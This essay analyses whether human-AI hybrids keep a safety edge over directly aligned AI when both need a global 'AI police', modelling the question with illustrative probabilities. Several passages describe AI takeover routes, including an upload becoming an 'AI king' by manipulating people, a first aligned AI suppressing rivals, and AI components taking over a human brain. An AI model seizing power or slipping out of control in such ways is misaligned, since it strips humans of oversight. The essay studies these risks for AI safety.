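# Does needing an AI police cancel the safety advantage of human-AI hybrids?

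## Human-AI hybrids, the second transition and the proposed AI police

A human-AI hybrid is a person, or a computer emulation of a person, joined so closely to AI components that the two act as one agent. Proponents expect the human core, the part that comes from a human brain, to supply the goals. The rest of the hybrid consists of implants that exchange signals with the brain, AI tools for particular jobs, and an exocortex, which is external computing that works as an extension of the brain. A pure AI is an AI system with no human part.

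A human-AI hybrid might be a chemist with an implant that links her cortex to a bank of computers. When she wonders whether a molecule will bind to a certain protein, the implant sends out the question before she has put it into words. One tool runs a simulation, another searches the literature, and the answer comes back to her much as a memory would. She still decides which molecules are worth making and why, though the computers carry out most of the steps in between. No such person exists yet. An emulation would go further, attaching the same tools to a digital model of her whole brain that is detailed enough to think as she does.

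The hybrid path is to reach superhuman intelligence through beings like this chemist while somebody holds pure AI back. The direct path is to build pure AI whose goals its makers have aligned with human ones. Proposals for hybrids are fairly old, and *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many of them. Hans Moravec proposed that people keep up with machines by moving their minds into computers. Ray Kurzweil expected brain-computer interfaces first, then tiny robots inside the brain, and finally full uploading. Peter Turney suggested linking AI directly to human brains so that the two would become one entity. These proposals were largely about keeping pace with machines. The argument that hybrids would also be *safe* is separate and rests on a claim about what alignment is.

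### One agent instead of two

Alignment is usually described as a problem between two parties, a human with goals and a machine that should share them but may not. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that this problem disappears for an AI built around a human core, because there is only one agent, whose values continue to evolve as a person's do.

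Human-AI hybrids are attractive because they avoid a problem on the direct path, where somebody has to get human values into a machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that moral philosophy has found no satisfactory way to write those values down. In their example, a machine that maximised the satisfaction of human preferences might rewire people's brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy. Nobody has to write down the chemist's values for her, because she already has them, including the ones she could not put into words.

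*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), the later, published version of the same work, keeps the claim that a hybrid is one agent but adds that misalignment can return if the human core is not aligned with the rest of humanity, which makes that person's ethics crucial. Joining human and machine therefore removes the misalignment between them but may create misalignment between one very powerful human and everyone else. The claim also assumes that the join produces one agent with the core's values. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that this depends on the kind of extension. One that copies the brain's architecture and grows into it slowly might leave a person roughly as she was, whereas programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain works.

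### Bostrom's second transition

Even if the human and the AI are joined successfully and the person is decent, a further difficulty remains. Its best-known statement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks in chapter 14 whether it would be good for whole brain emulation to arrive before AI. Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 27* (2015), lists three supposed benefits and Bostrom's doubts about each.

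The first benefit is that people understand the performance of human minds better than that of a novel machine. This holds for a faithful copy, but once someone starts to modify the copy, there is much less basis for predicting what it will do. In any case, engineers can carefully design an AI to be understandable.

The second is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom worried that a copy accurate enough to do economically useful work might not be accurate enough to preserve its original's values. He also doubted whether human nature is a desirable template, given how people often behave.

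The third is that emulations might bring a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from human-level to greatly superhuman capability. Bostrom thought it unclear why they would, but he offered two possible reasons. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI can, so there may be less hardware overhang, meaning spare computing power that the first system could exploit. And an AI might absorb all the available computing power into one giant intellect, while emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers. A slower takeoff would make control easier, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers coexist and none is in charge, and Bostrom counted that as a drawback. Grace was also not persuaded that takeoff would be slower, and in her notes she pointed to a reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

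Another risk is that work on emulation could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation but doesn't reproduce any particular person closely enough to count as an emulation. Such an AI would lack the values that an emulation is supposed to inherit, and Bostrom thought it would probably be worse than the AI that researchers would otherwise have built.

Even if emulations arrive and the world handles their arrival safely, somebody can still build pure AI afterwards, which Bostrom regarded as "an ultimately more powerful form of machine intelligence". The rest of this dispute depends on the possibility of this later step, which he called a second transition. Extended to hybrids, the term means the step from a world led by emulations or hybrids to one led by pure AI.

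Sotala and Yampolskiy expected pure AI to eventually outperform uploads (emulated people) in every field, because many of the advantages of being digital depend on a mind being easy to modify. Human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, whereas programmers who write an AI in the traditional way have to keep it modifiable to manage the project at all. They thought uploads might still keep control of such AI for a while, since uploads would already have some of the same advantages.

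Bostrom did not think the second transition must be as dangerous as a first encounter between ordinary humans and superhuman AI. Grace's summary gives four reasons why it might be milder:

- It should be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast compared with the new AI.
- Control is probably easier when the minds in control differ less, cognitively, from the AI.
- If emulations are smarter than people are now, they bring some of the benefits of cognitive enhancement to the work of making AI safe.
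- The group that leads in emulation would extend its lead, and could perhaps develop AI with little disturbance from rivals.

According to Grace, he concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear once the risk of a second transition is added. Both transitions can be safer than going straight to AI while their combined risk is higher. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if pure AI arrives without emulations before it, *e* the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *a* the chance of catastrophe in the later transition to AI, given that the world survived the earlier one. The emulation-first route ends in catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*), so it is safer only if this number is below *p*. If, to use invented figures, *p* is 20 per cent and *e* and *a* are 12 per cent each, the two transitions together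 carry a risk of about 22.6 per cent. If *a* falls to 5 per cent, the total drops to 16.4 per cent, and if *a* is zero, the total is 12 per cent. Supporters of the emulation-first route therefore have a strong motive to reduce *a*, and one way to do so would be to prevent the second transition altogether.

Bostrom wrote this about emulations. Others have applied it to people with implants, and I think the danger applies to them more than the reassurance does.

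The danger is that somebody builds a pure AI that needs no human part, which is as possible in a world of implants as in a world of emulations. Emulations were reassuring largely because they would be numerous and fast. Nobody can copy a biological brain or run it at a hundred times its normal speed, so a world led by people with implants would have fewer and slower minds to deal with the new AI (whether the human part becomes a bottleneck is a separate dispute). But the doubt about modified emulations applies to implants from the start, because a hybrid is a modified mind by definition.

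### From a risk to a police

Turchin and Denkenberger considered several kinds of systems with humans inside them: a person with implants and an exocortex, a net of enhanced people connected through neural interfaces, a swarm of uploads, and even companies and states that improve themselves with AI. They argued that in each of these, a more powerful AI can appear that no longer needs the humans. From this risk, which Bostrom had raised, they concluded that any such system "must create AI police" to prevent a second transition. The published version replaces "must" with "would need to", but the requirement is the same.

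An AI police, broadly defined, is a worldwide system that detects and stops forbidden AI, regardless of who or what staffs it. In one passage, Turchin and colleagues described it more specifically as a net of narrow AIs that keeps self-improving AI from appearing. Elsewhere they compared a police made up of many AIs to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit.

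They placed the net of narrow AIs on a scale of four versions of the AI Nanny, a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel's Nanny is a powerful but limited AI that would keep the world under control until people understand how to build superintelligence safely. He wanted it to be somewhat more intelligent than a human, connect to worldwide surveillance, command a large force of robots and have an explicit set of goals. The simplest version on the scale is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban. Another version puts a human upload in charge.

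Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that narrow AIs could do a similar job, which was to enforce common rules under plans to integrate AI into society. Such plans need strong enforcement against unsafe systems, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that humans and narrow AIs could not provide it indefinitely, because even a slow takeoff would eventually give general AI great power. The enforcers would have to include general AIs with reliably good values. If they are right, a police for the hybrid path might depend on the same alignment work that hybrids were meant to make unnecessary.

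Bostrom's risk makes an AI police necessary only if we also assume that the second transition must not happen, or at least not yet. Turchin and Denkenberger did not state this assumption explicitly. Bostrom's four reasons fit a different plan, in which emulations prepare for the second transition and then manage it themselves. Even that plan probably needs some policing, since a careless rival could build pure AI while the careful group is still preparing. But the police would then be needed only temporarily, and the hybrids would contribute by using that time well.

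Timing makes the requirement harder to meet. Emulations or hybrids may not arrive before pure AI, although the phrase "second transition" suggests that they will. Turchin and colleagues wrote that most ways of putting humans inside AI are lagging, and that uploading is far away if it is possible at all. If pure AI is within reach sooner, somebody has to hold it back before the first capable hybrid exists, so hybrids cannot staff that early police.

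### Safe AI in one place and safe AI everywhere

Turchin and his co-authors built both versions of their work around a distinction between local and global solutions, which suggests that the need for policing is not specific to hybrids. A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Alignment and boxing, which means confining an AI so that it cannot act on the outside world, are both local. Even if one laboratory aligns its own system perfectly, another can still build an unaligned one.

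Turchin and colleagues saw two ways for a local solution to become global. An outside mechanism such as an international agreement can spread it, or the first AI built on it can become the only power in the world, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Many writers on AI safety have assumed the second, in which the first superintelligent AI stops all others, so that aligning that one system would solve the whole problem. Turchin and colleagues thought this assumption was dangerous to rely on. An AI made in the United States would have to stop China from creating another, which could amount to an act of war. Rivals who saw this coming might launch a nuclear strike first, and if their own AIs were already far along, the result could be a war between AIs with humanity caught between them.

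The direct path therefore also needs protection from dangerous systems elsewhere. Its supporters must either accept a takeover by the first aligned AI, with the risks just described, or find another way to stop those systems, and an AI police is an obvious candidate.

Turchin and colleagues listed "humans inside AI" as one of four groups of global solutions, alongside no AI, one AI and many AIs. But one well-behaved hybrid does no more to stop a distant laboratory from building dangerous AI than one well-behaved machine does. By their own definition, the hybrid path therefore counts as a global solution only if it includes an AI police. Their possible foundations for such a police included human uploads, but also Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal for a large collection of narrow superintelligent tools with no human mind at the centre.

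If an AI police force can hold back dangerous AI everywhere, is the hybrid path still any safer than the direct path would be under the same protection? If so, is that because hybrids would make more capable, trustworthy or legitimate police than aligned AI or ordinary human institutions?

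## The argument that a shared police removes the hybrids' advantage

A critic of the hybrid path could answer that it is no safer at all once both paths have the same police. Turchin and Denkenberger published the two claims this answer starts from, that hybrids need a police and that alignment makes only one system safe, but they did not draw the critic's conclusion. The argument in the following form is a reconstruction:

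1. Pure AI can eventually outcompete hybrids, so a world led by hybrids stays safe only while something stops pure AI.
2. Only an AI police could stop it everywhere, so the hybrid path needs one.
3. The direct path needs protection from other laboratories' AI too.
4. A police that can protect hybrids can protect directly aligned AI just as well.
5. Therefore the hybrid path has no safety advantage over the direct path.

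The worry behind step 1 is older than the idea of an AI police. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described futures in which unguided competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that if human researchers can design AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities), emulated researchers can design it faster. She concluded that a world of emulations is unstable and ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. An AI police is one way to bring about such a halt.

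The history of the AI Nanny gives some support to step 4. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to protect the search for a safe superintelligence, and that plan does not depend on hybrids. Turchin, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, wanted similar protection for uploads. He wrote that the route through uploads may have a significant safety advantage if there is a lot of time, and that an AI police could provide this time. But if a police can provide time for brain scanning, researchers could also use that time to work on alignment. Turchin's answer is that they would waste it, since his draft assumes that nobody can build a safe self-improving superintelligence. Supporters of hybrids who are less pessimistic about alignment need a different answer.

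Hybrids also face a problem if an AI police is impossible. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that hard limits on AI would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to police software that anyone can copy endlessly for free. If governments can't do that, pure AI eventually overtakes the hybrids. On the direct path, the first aligned AI might still stop all the others, though that would be dangerous. So the critic thinks hybrids have no safety advantage over the direct path, whether or not an AI police is possible.

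### A shared police keeps the better path ahead

Steps 1 to 4 do not establish step 5. Let *h* be the chance that hybrids turn out well, *a* the chance that directly aligned AI turns out well, and *e* the chance that the police works for as long as the world needs it. (In the earlier comparison of one transition with two, similar letters stood for chances of catastrophe.) Suppose each path also needs the police to work in order to succeed, and that the chances are independent. The hybrid path then succeeds with probability *h* × *e* and the direct path with probability *a* × *e*.

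The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates. If *h* is 0.6, *a* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the hybrid path scores 0.30 and the direct path 0.15. With a perfect police the scores would be 0.60 and 0.30, so an unreliable police halves the hybrids' lead. But hybrids are still twice as likely to succeed, and this ratio is the same for any value of *e* above zero. A better police widens the gap, whereas the critic's argument requires it to narrow the gap.

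An AI police protects both paths from AI that somebody else builds. Whether the protected system is itself safe is a separate matter, which *h* and *a* measure. In the same way, a navy that escorts two ships protects both from pirates, but the leakier ship is still more likely to sink. In Turchin and Denkenberger's terms, the police provides the global solution for both paths, but each path still needs its own local solution.

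A poor police does make the choice of path less important. If *e* is only 0.1, the scores are 0.06 and 0.03, and a difference in cost or speed might well matter more than the 0.03 gap between them.

The hybrids' lead therefore depends on *h* being larger than *a*. This fits Bostrom's view of emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem (keeping a superintelligent AI under control). In the model, that pessimism corresponds to a low *a*.

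### Four versions that can succeed

The critic's argument can still work if the police does more than multiply both scores by the same number. The police might give alignment research more time, or might itself have to be an aligned AI. One path might also need more policing than the other, or have drawbacks that the other avoids. The table gives two examples of the case in which the police is an aligned AI, and one of each other case.

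| Version | What changes | Hybrid path | Direct path | Hybrids lead only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Nothing | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | *h* is above *a* |
| Time | *a* rises to 0.55 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | *h* is above the new *a* |
| Prerequisite | The police must be a fully aligned AI | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Never |
| Prerequisite, limited AI | The police AI is easier to align, with chance *p* = 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | *h* × *p* is above *a* |
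| Unequal demand | *e* falls to 0.2 for hybrids only | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Their police is more than *a* ÷ *h* times as likely to work |
| Added cost | Altering people avoids catastrophe with chance *c* = 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | *h* × *c* is above *a* |

### Time: the police ends the race

The figure of 0.3 for direct alignment might describe laboratories racing each other. Salamon noted that an arms race gives developers a reason to drop safety for speed. An effective police removes that reason, because a careless rival can no longer finish a system first. Researchers can then spend ten years testing a system instead of ten weeks, and *a* rises towards *h*.

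A police might also allow second attempts. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification (HIA), treats AGI as a problem on which people get only one try, because the first failure kills everyone. But a police that can stop a misaligned AI anywhere might also stop one whose makers meant well. If those makers could make three independent attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is higher than the hybrids' 0.6.

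Hybrids could have second attempts too, and three tries with a 0.6 chance of success each give about a 0.94 chance overall. However, Turchin argued that people can already test uploads fairly safely and solve most problems as they appear, because an upload is unlikely to improve itself explosively. If he is right, the 0.6 may already include the benefit of trying again, and the police would mainly help the direct path. Even so, the calculation probably overstates the direct path's chances. Researchers who misunderstand alignment may make the same mistake three times, and an AI police may fail to stop a more capable AI.

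More time would not necessarily put the direct path ahead. Without a race, the makers of hybrids would also work more carefully, so there is no particular reason to expect *a* to rise above *h*.

Writers also disagree about how much *a* would rise. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that theory-first alignment research did very little to show how to align powerful AI, so a long ban on advanced models might barely change *a*. *HIA and X-risk part 1* says the bottleneck is ideas, and therefore brainpower. The hope, which it attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that somebody delays AGI for a while and much smarter people then solve alignment. *New cause area*, an essay that favours genetic methods of making people smarter, calls a pause the top priority but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out".

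People enhanced only by genetics have no AI parts, so they are not hybrids. But hybrids could also do the research on aligning pure AI, which would combine the two paths. This plan succeeds if the hybrids turn out well, they manage to align pure AI, and the police works throughout. If their chance of aligning it is 0.9, the plan's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.27. That is well above the 0.15 for ordinary researchers if extra time does not help them, but slightly below the 0.275 if it helps them a lot.

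Emulations could also give researchers more time to work on safety, even without a police. Salamon imagined a project with a four-year lead over its rivals, the lead she gave the United States for the nuclear bomb. If that project reached emulation first and ran its researchers a thousand times faster, they could do four thousand years of safety work in those four years. People with implants would not get a comparable speedup. Even for emulations, experiments that need a lot of computing power would speed up much less than pure thought, because the computers would not get faster along with the researchers.

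### Prerequisite: the police is itself an aligned AI

Suppose that only an advanced AI could watch every laboratory and data centre on Earth, and that everyone's safety would depend on its goals. For the hybrid path to be safe, it would then need three things: decent hybrids, an aligned AI and a police that works. The direct path needs only the last two, because anyone who can align a superintelligence can presumably align a police as well. The hybrid path's chance of success is therefore the direct path's chance multiplied by *h*, the chance of getting decent hybrids, so it is lower unless *h* is exactly 1.

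Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this kind of objection to Goertzel's Nanny. As Turchin and Denkenberger reported it, making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and Denkenberger agreed that this was true of a highly intelligent Nanny, but they thought a weaker system might be strong enough to control AI research and still weak enough for people to control.

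Here *p* is the chance of successfully aligning such a limited AI. Hybrids then score higher than the direct path only if *h* × *p* is greater than *a*, which in this case requires *p* to be above 0.5. Hybrids score 0.12 when *p* is 0.4 and 0.24 when *p* is 0.8, compared with 0.15 for the direct path.

This condition also shows how much people would learn from building such a police. If everyone who can align a superintelligence can also align a limited police, then success with the police raises the chance of aligning a superintelligence from *a* to *a* ÷ *p*. When *p* is 0.5, that chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the same as the hybrids' figure. A trustworthy AI police would therefore be evidence that alignment is easier than people had feared, and the less likely the police had seemed beforehand, the stronger this evidence would be.

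Supporters of hybrids can avoid the problem if ordinary people run the police with narrow AI, since nobody then has to align an advanced AI. Turchin thought the most plausible Nanny was a group of people equipped with narrow AI, probably inside an organisation like the US National Security Agency. He considered this more realistic in the near term than an upload, but less moral.

Another solution is for the hybrids to be the police. The same decent hybrids would lead the world and guard it, so *h* would count once, and the score would return to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Turchin gave this reply to Bostrom's second transition, arguing that an AI Nanny based on an upload would prevent that transition. He needs a reply like this more than most people do, because if alignment is as hopeless as he assumes, a police that requires an aligned superintelligence is hopeless too. But hybrids cannot staff the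 police that the world needs before hybrids exist.

### Unequal demand: one path needs more policing

Step 4 of the argument also assumes that the police would work equally well for both paths. If it works less well for hybrids, they can still keep their advantage if their larger *h* makes up for the difference. With *h* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.3, their police must be more than half as likely to work as the direct path's. If extra time raises *a* to 0.55, their police must be more than about 92 per cent as likely to work.

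The length of time the police must last could make a large difference. If any police has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 30 per cent chance of lasting 60. Suppose alignment takes 20 years and the hybrid path needs protection for 60. The direct path then scores about 0.20 and the hybrids about 0.18. On these assumptions, hybrids lose their lead once they need protection for about 34 years longer than the direct path. Preventing the second transition forever is harder still, because a police with a fixed yearly chance of failure eventually fails.

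The direct path might not even need a police, if the first aligned AI can stop all the others. If it were certain to do so, the direct path would score 0.30, the same as hybrids whose police works half the time.

The two paths could need police that differ in strength as well as duration. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach full emulation without first producing partial emulations, which would give AI researchers dangerous capabilities. A plan based on emulations might therefore need stricter policing. But police for the direct path would have to tell aligned AI from unaligned AI, which may be harder than forbidding all pure AI.

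### Added cost: only one path alters people

Both paths have the drawbacks of the police, such as worldwide surveillance and the use of force, but the hybrid path also requires changing human minds. Let *c* be the chance that the world gets through that change without a catastrophe. The hybrids' score becomes *h* × *c* × *e*, and with the original figures it is lower than the other path's score if *c* is below 0.5.

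The changes could damage the values that made the human core attractive. Salamon thought that emulations could improve themselves by editing their brains, but that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Turchin considered the objection that an upload's values might be uncannily similar to human values without being the same, and replied that people could test for such faults. He also listed the danger that a small tweak could unbalance an upload much as a drug would, and thought life without a body or friends might affect its state of mind.

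The AI parts could also end up in control. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* warns that a fast connection to an unaligned AI might make it easier for the AI to take over the person's brain, or might lead the AI to remove the human from the pair.

People could also create dangers by competing for the technology. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* describes how pressure to win a race would tempt even well-meaning groups to take shortcuts. It also predicts that expensive technology would take years to spread in rich countries and longer in poorer ones. An AI police would not prevent any of this unless its job included policing enhancement.

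Some of these dangers may already be part of *h*. If *h* includes the chance that a hybrid's values go wrong, *c* should cover only other catastrophes, such as a war over access to implants, so that the same failure isn't counted twice. Smaller harms don't appear in the scores. A faulty implant that leaves a volunteer with severe depression may not change the chance of a global catastrophe, but that harm is still a reason against the path, especially when the scores are close.

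Several small effects can also combine to reverse the order. Suppose that extra time raises *a* only to 0.45, *c* is 0.85, and a police for hybrids is 80 per cent as likely to work as one for aligned AI. Any one of these changes alone would leave the hybrids ahead, but together they give the hybrids 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.4, or about 0.20, and the direct path 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.23. A critic therefore doesn't need to show that any single version of the argument is enough on its own.

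### When the chances are linked

Multiplying *h* or *a* by *e* is correct only if the chances are independent, and they probably aren't. A world with competent institutions, for example, is more likely both to run a good police and to align AI carefully. For the direct path, *e* should instead be multiplied by the chance that alignment succeeds *given that the police works*, which may be well above the overall 0.3.

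With *a* at 0.3 and *e* at 0.5, the chance that alignment and the police both succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30. For hybrids, with *h* at 0.6, the range is 0.10 to 0.50. These ranges overlap, so dependence between the outcomes could reverse the order of the two paths even if *h*, *a* and *e* stay the same. The paths tie at 0.30 if alignment succeeds only where the police works and the hybrids' success is independent of the police.

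The link could be negative for hybrids. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons why amplification might do harm, some of which its author does not believe. One is "regulatory escape". Smarter people might speed up AI research, which depends on difficult ideas, more than they speed up regulation. Regulation also depends on patient explanation and on officials taking time to understand the danger, and most of these officials would not be enhanced. AI researchers could then outrun the regulators, as tax evaders sometimes do. If the police has only a 0.2 chance of working in worlds where hybrids turn out well, hybrids score 0.12, below the 0.15 of an unlinked direct path, even if the overall chance of a working police is still 0.5.

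But the link could also be positive, because hybrids who turn out well might make the police better.

### Where better enforcers enter the argument

Anyone who says that hybrids would be better enforcers is claiming a higher *e* for the hybrid path. A police force works only if it can find and stop forbidden AI, if it doesn't abuse its power and if enough states accept it. If these three conditions are independent and each has a 0.8 chance of being met, *e* is about 0.51. Raising one of these chances to 0.95 increases *e* to about 0.61.

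Salamon argued that an emulation could be much more predictable than an ordinary official, because its operators can test it, restart it from the same saved state and test it again, and then give it a narrow role within a larger system. She thought that moral objections might prevent this. Turchin added that people could follow an upload's stream of thought and choose a candidate trained in moral philosophy and AI safety. But he also listed human traits that would make for a bad Nanny, including a tendency to abuse power and the idea of revolt, and noted that an upload might feel like a prisoner or a slave.

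A higher *e* helps the hybrid path most if the direct path can't use the same police on equal terms. Suppose a police staffed by hybrids has a 0.8 chance of working if the hybrids turn out well. The hybrid path then scores 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The direct path could use the same police, but it would then need both the hybrids and the aligned AI to turn out well. It would score 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.144, slightly less than the 0.15 it gets from an ordinary police with an *e* of 0.5. The hybrid path has the same problem if its police relies on an aligned AI. Step 4 of the critic's argument is therefore most plausible for a police that relies on neither hybrids nor an aligned AI, such as ordinary officials with narrow AI.

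Defenders of hybrids must also avoid counting trustworthiness twice. If *h* is the chance that hybrids keep decent goals while they hold great power, it already includes the chance that they don't abuse their position as police. Defenders can then claim a higher *e* for hybrids only if hybrids are better at stopping forbidden AI or if more states accept them.

How much better hybrids have to be at policing depends on alignment. While *a* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.6, they don't need to be better at all. If extra time raises *a* to 0.7, they have to be about 17 per cent more likely to succeed than whoever protects the direct path, which means an *e* above 0.58 if the direct path's protectors have an *e* of 0.5.

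## The case for hybrids as the police

Turchin made the most detailed case for putting a human mind in charge of an AI police. He was pessimistic about alignment and believed that only another AI could stop people from building superintelligence. He therefore proposed making the policing AI out of a person.

### Why Turchin wanted a human mind

Turchin thought alignment was hard because it asks a weaker agent to control a vastly stronger one with a very different kind of mind. People hold many values at once, so a machine that obeys a command literally can violate values that nobody thought to mention. A command that is safe for a weak machine may be dangerous for a strong one. A weak system told to reduce road deaths might retime the traffic lights, while a far stronger one might keep everybody indoors. A machine also shouldn't have every human value (Turchin's example is a sex drive), so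 somebody has to decide which to leave out.

He gave less argument for the premise that only AI can stop AI. His reason seems to be the size of the job, since the police would have to monitor and control every place in the world. He imagined the AI police as an operating system for most computers, so anyone who tried to build forbidden AI would probably be using a machine the police already controlled. It would also look for terrorists before they acted.

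Turchin thought Goertzel's Nanny would be too intelligent to control, so he wanted one about as intelligent as a person. He considered an upload the safest candidate.

An upload would already have human values and understand what a rule is for. Turchin contrasted such an upload with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that follows its instruction to make paperclips so blindly that it destroys everything else. A person with orders to stop dangerous AI would know that nobody wanted her to bomb every city with a data centre.

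An upload would also struggle to make itself smarter. Turchin put its size at about 10¹⁵ bytes, or a million gigabytes, and with only an ordinary person's working memory, it couldn't hold enough of its own messy code in mind to redesign it. Its operators could still improve its performance by speeding it up or running several copies, and they could measure and reverse these gains. Turchin estimated that running an upload a thousand times faster would multiply its performance only by roughly the logarithm of a thousand, which is 3 in base ten and about 7 in natural logarithms. A group of ordinary people could then still understand its reasoning and check what it did.

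An upload could police against superintelligence even if its own intelligence were kept limited, because its task would be to stop forbidden AI *before* it became superintelligent. It could do this with speed, copies of itself and control of other people's computers.

The upload's failures would also be familiar. People have long experience of anger and depression in one another, whereas an alien mind might fail in ways nobody had thought to look for. Turchin wanted to surround the upload with narrow AI that would record its thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour, detect mental illness and prevent unauthorised copying. He relied on these tools to correct many of the human failings he listed. They would also connect the upload to databases and other AI systems, making it a hybrid and not just an emulation.

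### His answer to the second transition

Turchin's one-sentence answer to Bostrom's worry about a second transition is that people would use the upload itself to prevent superintelligence. Bostrom's objection is strongest against a world of many uploads who go about their own business and hope that nobody overtakes them. Turchin's upload, however, would be the first and only AI, and its main job would be to prevent others. He gave a similar answer to the worry that somebody might use evolutionary methods to turn uploads into something unpredictable. The Nanny would stop such experiments, and once its makers had tested it, they would protect its internal workings against reverse engineering.

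The answer works only if the upload can get that much power. Turchin and Denkenberger described a fast upload that becomes an "AI king" by manipulating people and designing new weapons. They acknowledged that putting an upload in charge of the world was controversial on technical, political and moral grounds. They also described a gentler, commercial route, in which someone sells cheap, safe "robotic brains", possibly based on an upload, that can do almost any task customers want. This would remove much of the economic reason to build other AIs and spread the safe design nearly everywhere, so that it could act as a global Nanny.

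The plan also depends heavily on who is uploaded. Besides having the right training, Turchin's volunteer would need to be happy to have many copies and willing to die for the brain scan. He compared this person to an astronaut. The volunteer's reward would be immortality, some form of global power, and either eternal fame or perhaps eternal hatred. Turchin knew of no suitable candidate and warned that somebody who looks ideal might be a psychopath. He would have preferred a council of different minds to a single "AI-president", but thought many fast copies of one person might be enough.

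### A state agency as the fallback

Uploading was too far off for Turchin to rely on it alone. Researchers had known every connection in a nematode worm's tiny nervous system for decades and still could not model it properly. He therefore looked for substitutes, including a functional model of the brain. Engineers would build it from modules that each do the job of one brain region without copying its neurons, then adjust the whole model until it behaved like a particular person. The main problem, he wrote, is that a model that is too simple and effective would be the kind of universal AI he wanted to prevent.

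His other fallback, the group of people with narrow AI in an agency like the NSA, needs no model of a brain. The group would have a global surveillance system, powerful analytic software (he mentioned Palantir), an effective way to divide up the work and the resources of a nuclear superpower behind it. Brain stimulators and training might enhance individual members. The organisation would act as the AI, with humans supplying its goals. Most of its members would be hybrids only in a loose sense, because they would read the computers' output on screens.

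Turchin's moral objection to this plan was that secret services do not share general human values and would probably reach world domination through illegal covert operations, including false-flag attacks and terrorism. He suggested that the agency could later adopt part of his other plan, using human-like AI to help its staff search for and share information, and perhaps eventually uploading one of them.

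### Shulman's superorganisms

Turchin wanted one trusted mind or a small council of them. The police might also need an enormous number of trusted minds that work together, and Shulman (2010) explained how emulations could provide them in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

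This willingness would be valuable at work. People do much better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored, so an employer could save an emulation at its best moment and start a new copy from that state for every short task. After each task, the employer would delete the copy and use the computing power for another. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on such tasks. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, while emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

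Shulman didn't think this required a very unusual psychology. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone who rejected that view might still accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death for their country. Competition would favour groups like this, because an emulation that produced a little more could outbid others for the computers they all need to stay alive.

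A similar procedure could produce trustworthy police. Like Salamon, Shulman thought operators could test copies of a saved emulation, for example in staged situations, while observing the software directly. A copy put to work would start with the same loyalties as the tested copies. Experience might gradually change those loyalties, so the copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and a fresh one would replace it. Billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with the same stable values.

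Inside one country, superorganisms could provide one watcher for every other resident. Shulman wrote that such a force could prohibit weapons of mass destruction, regulate experiments on emulations or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also create a permanent totalitarian state, which he called an existential risk in itself. So he was claiming that superorganisms could enforce almost any policy, good or terrible.

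Hybrids could help with a familiar problem in arms control. When two rival states agree to ban a dangerous technology, each wants to inspect the other, but neither wants to let in inspectors who may steal its secrets or help plan an attack. Shulman proposed joint teams with copies loyal to each side, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Every member could check what the team sees and raise the alarm independently. The team would be limited to short, public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle out secrets in code. Regularly restoring the team to an earlier saved state would make it forget what it had seen. A state could then prove that it was keeping to the treaty while revealing little else.

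Shulman wrote about dangerous technologies in general, but his scheme would fit a ban on pure AI well. AI laboratories have commercial and military secrets to protect, but they might accept inspectors who can look at everything and remember almost none of it. If enough superorganisms joined the arrangement, it could grow into a singleton made up of many groups.

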